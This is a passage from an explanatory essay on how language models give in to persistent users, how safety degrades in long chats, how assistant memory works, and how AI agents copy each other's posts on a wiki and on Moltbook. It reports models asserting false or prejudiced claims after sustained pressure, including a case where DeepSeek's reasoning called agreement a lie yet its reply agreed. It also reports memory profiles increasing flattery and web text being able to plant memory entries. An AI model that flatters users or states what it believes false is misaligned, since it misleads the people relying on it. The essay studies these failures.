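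Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *SPINE*. A language model played a confident, mistaken user who never gave in and had to find a new argument for every message. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false or prejudiced claim as its own view, without conditions. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had collapsed.

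| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include the 2 to 8% of questions that a model got wrong at first, so nearly all of these collapses followed a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score. A person who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

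These totals can only rise, because each collapse stays in the count, so they don't show that a model gets weaker as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 27% of its remaining false-fact questions in turns 6 to 10, but on only 15%, 11% and 17% in the next three blocks of five turns. The questions left by then may have been the easiest to defend. The results do show that a persistent user gets many chances to make a model collapse, and that a five-turn test misses many failures.

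Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with the user about the traffic lights at turn 12, although its reasoning had described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, which the reply left out. Few people would argue about traffic lights for that long, but someone with a fixed false belief about their health or family might persist that long.

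OpenAI acknowledged a related safety problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), writing that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly direct a person in crisis to a hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules after many messages, even if the user wasn't trying to cause this.

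By October, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations of this kind. In 2026 the company tried giving the model short summaries of earlier safety-related context. OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These are the company's own tests, but the method makes sense because a warning sign from much earlier may matter more than the last few messages, and a summary gives the model that information again.

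### What products remember

Memory lets one conversation affect later ones. ChatGPT keeps "saved memories" until the user deletes them. It can also add details from past chats to new ones, and it updates those details over time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from the user's history.

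Users can review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but removing something completely may take more than one step. According to an OpenAI help page, deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. Turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. Since August 2026, they have been able to view it by topic and edit or delete any part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude saves information about subjects such as health, religion and politics only if the user allows it. It does not store some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere,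 and you decide what's in it*.

A user can also reset Claude's whole memory or open an incognito chat that neither uses nor adds to it. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* notes that searching old chats has a separate setting, so a user who wants Claude to draw less on past chats has to check both settings.

All this gives users much more control than MegaHAL's users had. Each user's memory is also separate, as in A.L.I.C.E., so one person's details should not turn up in a stranger's chat. The memory can still change the answers its owner gets.

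*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, based on posts by people a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as too agreeable if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

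| Model | Too agreeable without context | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

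For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the tens of thousands of words it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, the company that writes the instruction is partly responsible for the flattery, as xAI was for Grok's posts. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests a model can have a memory without becoming more agreeable.

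The profiles in this experiment came from what the students had actually typed, so the experiment does not show what a false or hostile entry would do. The main risk is that an error saved in memory can return in every later chat, instead of ending with the chat where it occurred, and the user may never look at the list of saved memories. Memory systems also make mistakes when nobody has entered anything false. Windows Report gives OpenAI's score for factual recall as 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier, though a failure on that measure may be an omission rather than a falsehood.

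A hostile entry could come from text written by someone other than the user. If an assistant reads a web page for its user and saves something from it, the page's author has in effect added to the memory the assistant keeps for that user. The best clue here to how readily a model would act on such an entry comes from programs that found each other's notes on a public website.

### Agents that read each other's posts

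In June 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, on a series of timed questions. The agents found that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environment, and they began leaving answers there for other agents. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so the wiki served as their shared memory.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the complete record of edits to study how the agents chose their words. They looked at pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. The probability that an agent would write form A fitted the rule

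P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page, μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when it shows only A. Suppose both μ's are 5% and "R4" makes up 80% of the uses on a page. The next agent then writes "R4" with a probability of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 77%. Mark V. Shaney's table, which chose words purely by their frequency, would have given 80%.

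The agents kept more of their own habits in details such as capitalization. On a page that showed only "confirmed", they still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. When the more common form on the page differed from the more common form in recent edits elsewhere on the wiki, they followed the page 72% of the time.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population without access to the models. The evidence supports this well for names and wording. They also warn about planted procedures and planted claims about the right answer, but they did not measure whether agents copied false answers. The record also doesn't show which of the texts available to an agent it actually read.

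Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, more closely resembles an IRC channel full of bots. The agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters story cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

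The agents there seem to have had little lasting influence on each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. Agents also did not visibly move towards the kind of post that had earned them upvotes.

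In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about votes. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents also moved away from their self-descriptions as time passed, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of upvotes from the effect of time. Li, Li and Zhou's result is more convincing because they checked it against randomly shuffled votes.

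Feng and colleagues also found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The agents may have copied the tone of the post, or some subjects may provoke hostility in both posts and comments.

A forum's language can change even when none of its members change. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 Moltbook communities over 18 weeks and found that the communities' vocabularies grew further apart, although the agents that stayed longest did not become more alike. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

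The wiki and Moltbook results are compatible if agents copy mainly what is in their context at the time. On the wiki, agents were adding to a page they had probably just opened. The Moltbook studies looked at posts written later, when the other agent's words may no longer have been in the context. The researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents had any memory that could have put those words back into the context.

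Two text generators in an IRC channel could store each other's mistakes permanently, but these agents had to see the text again for it to affect them. The wiki made that easy because the median page stayed up for about fifteen days, hundreds of times as long as the agents that wrote on it ran. Its moderator eventually deleted almost everything.
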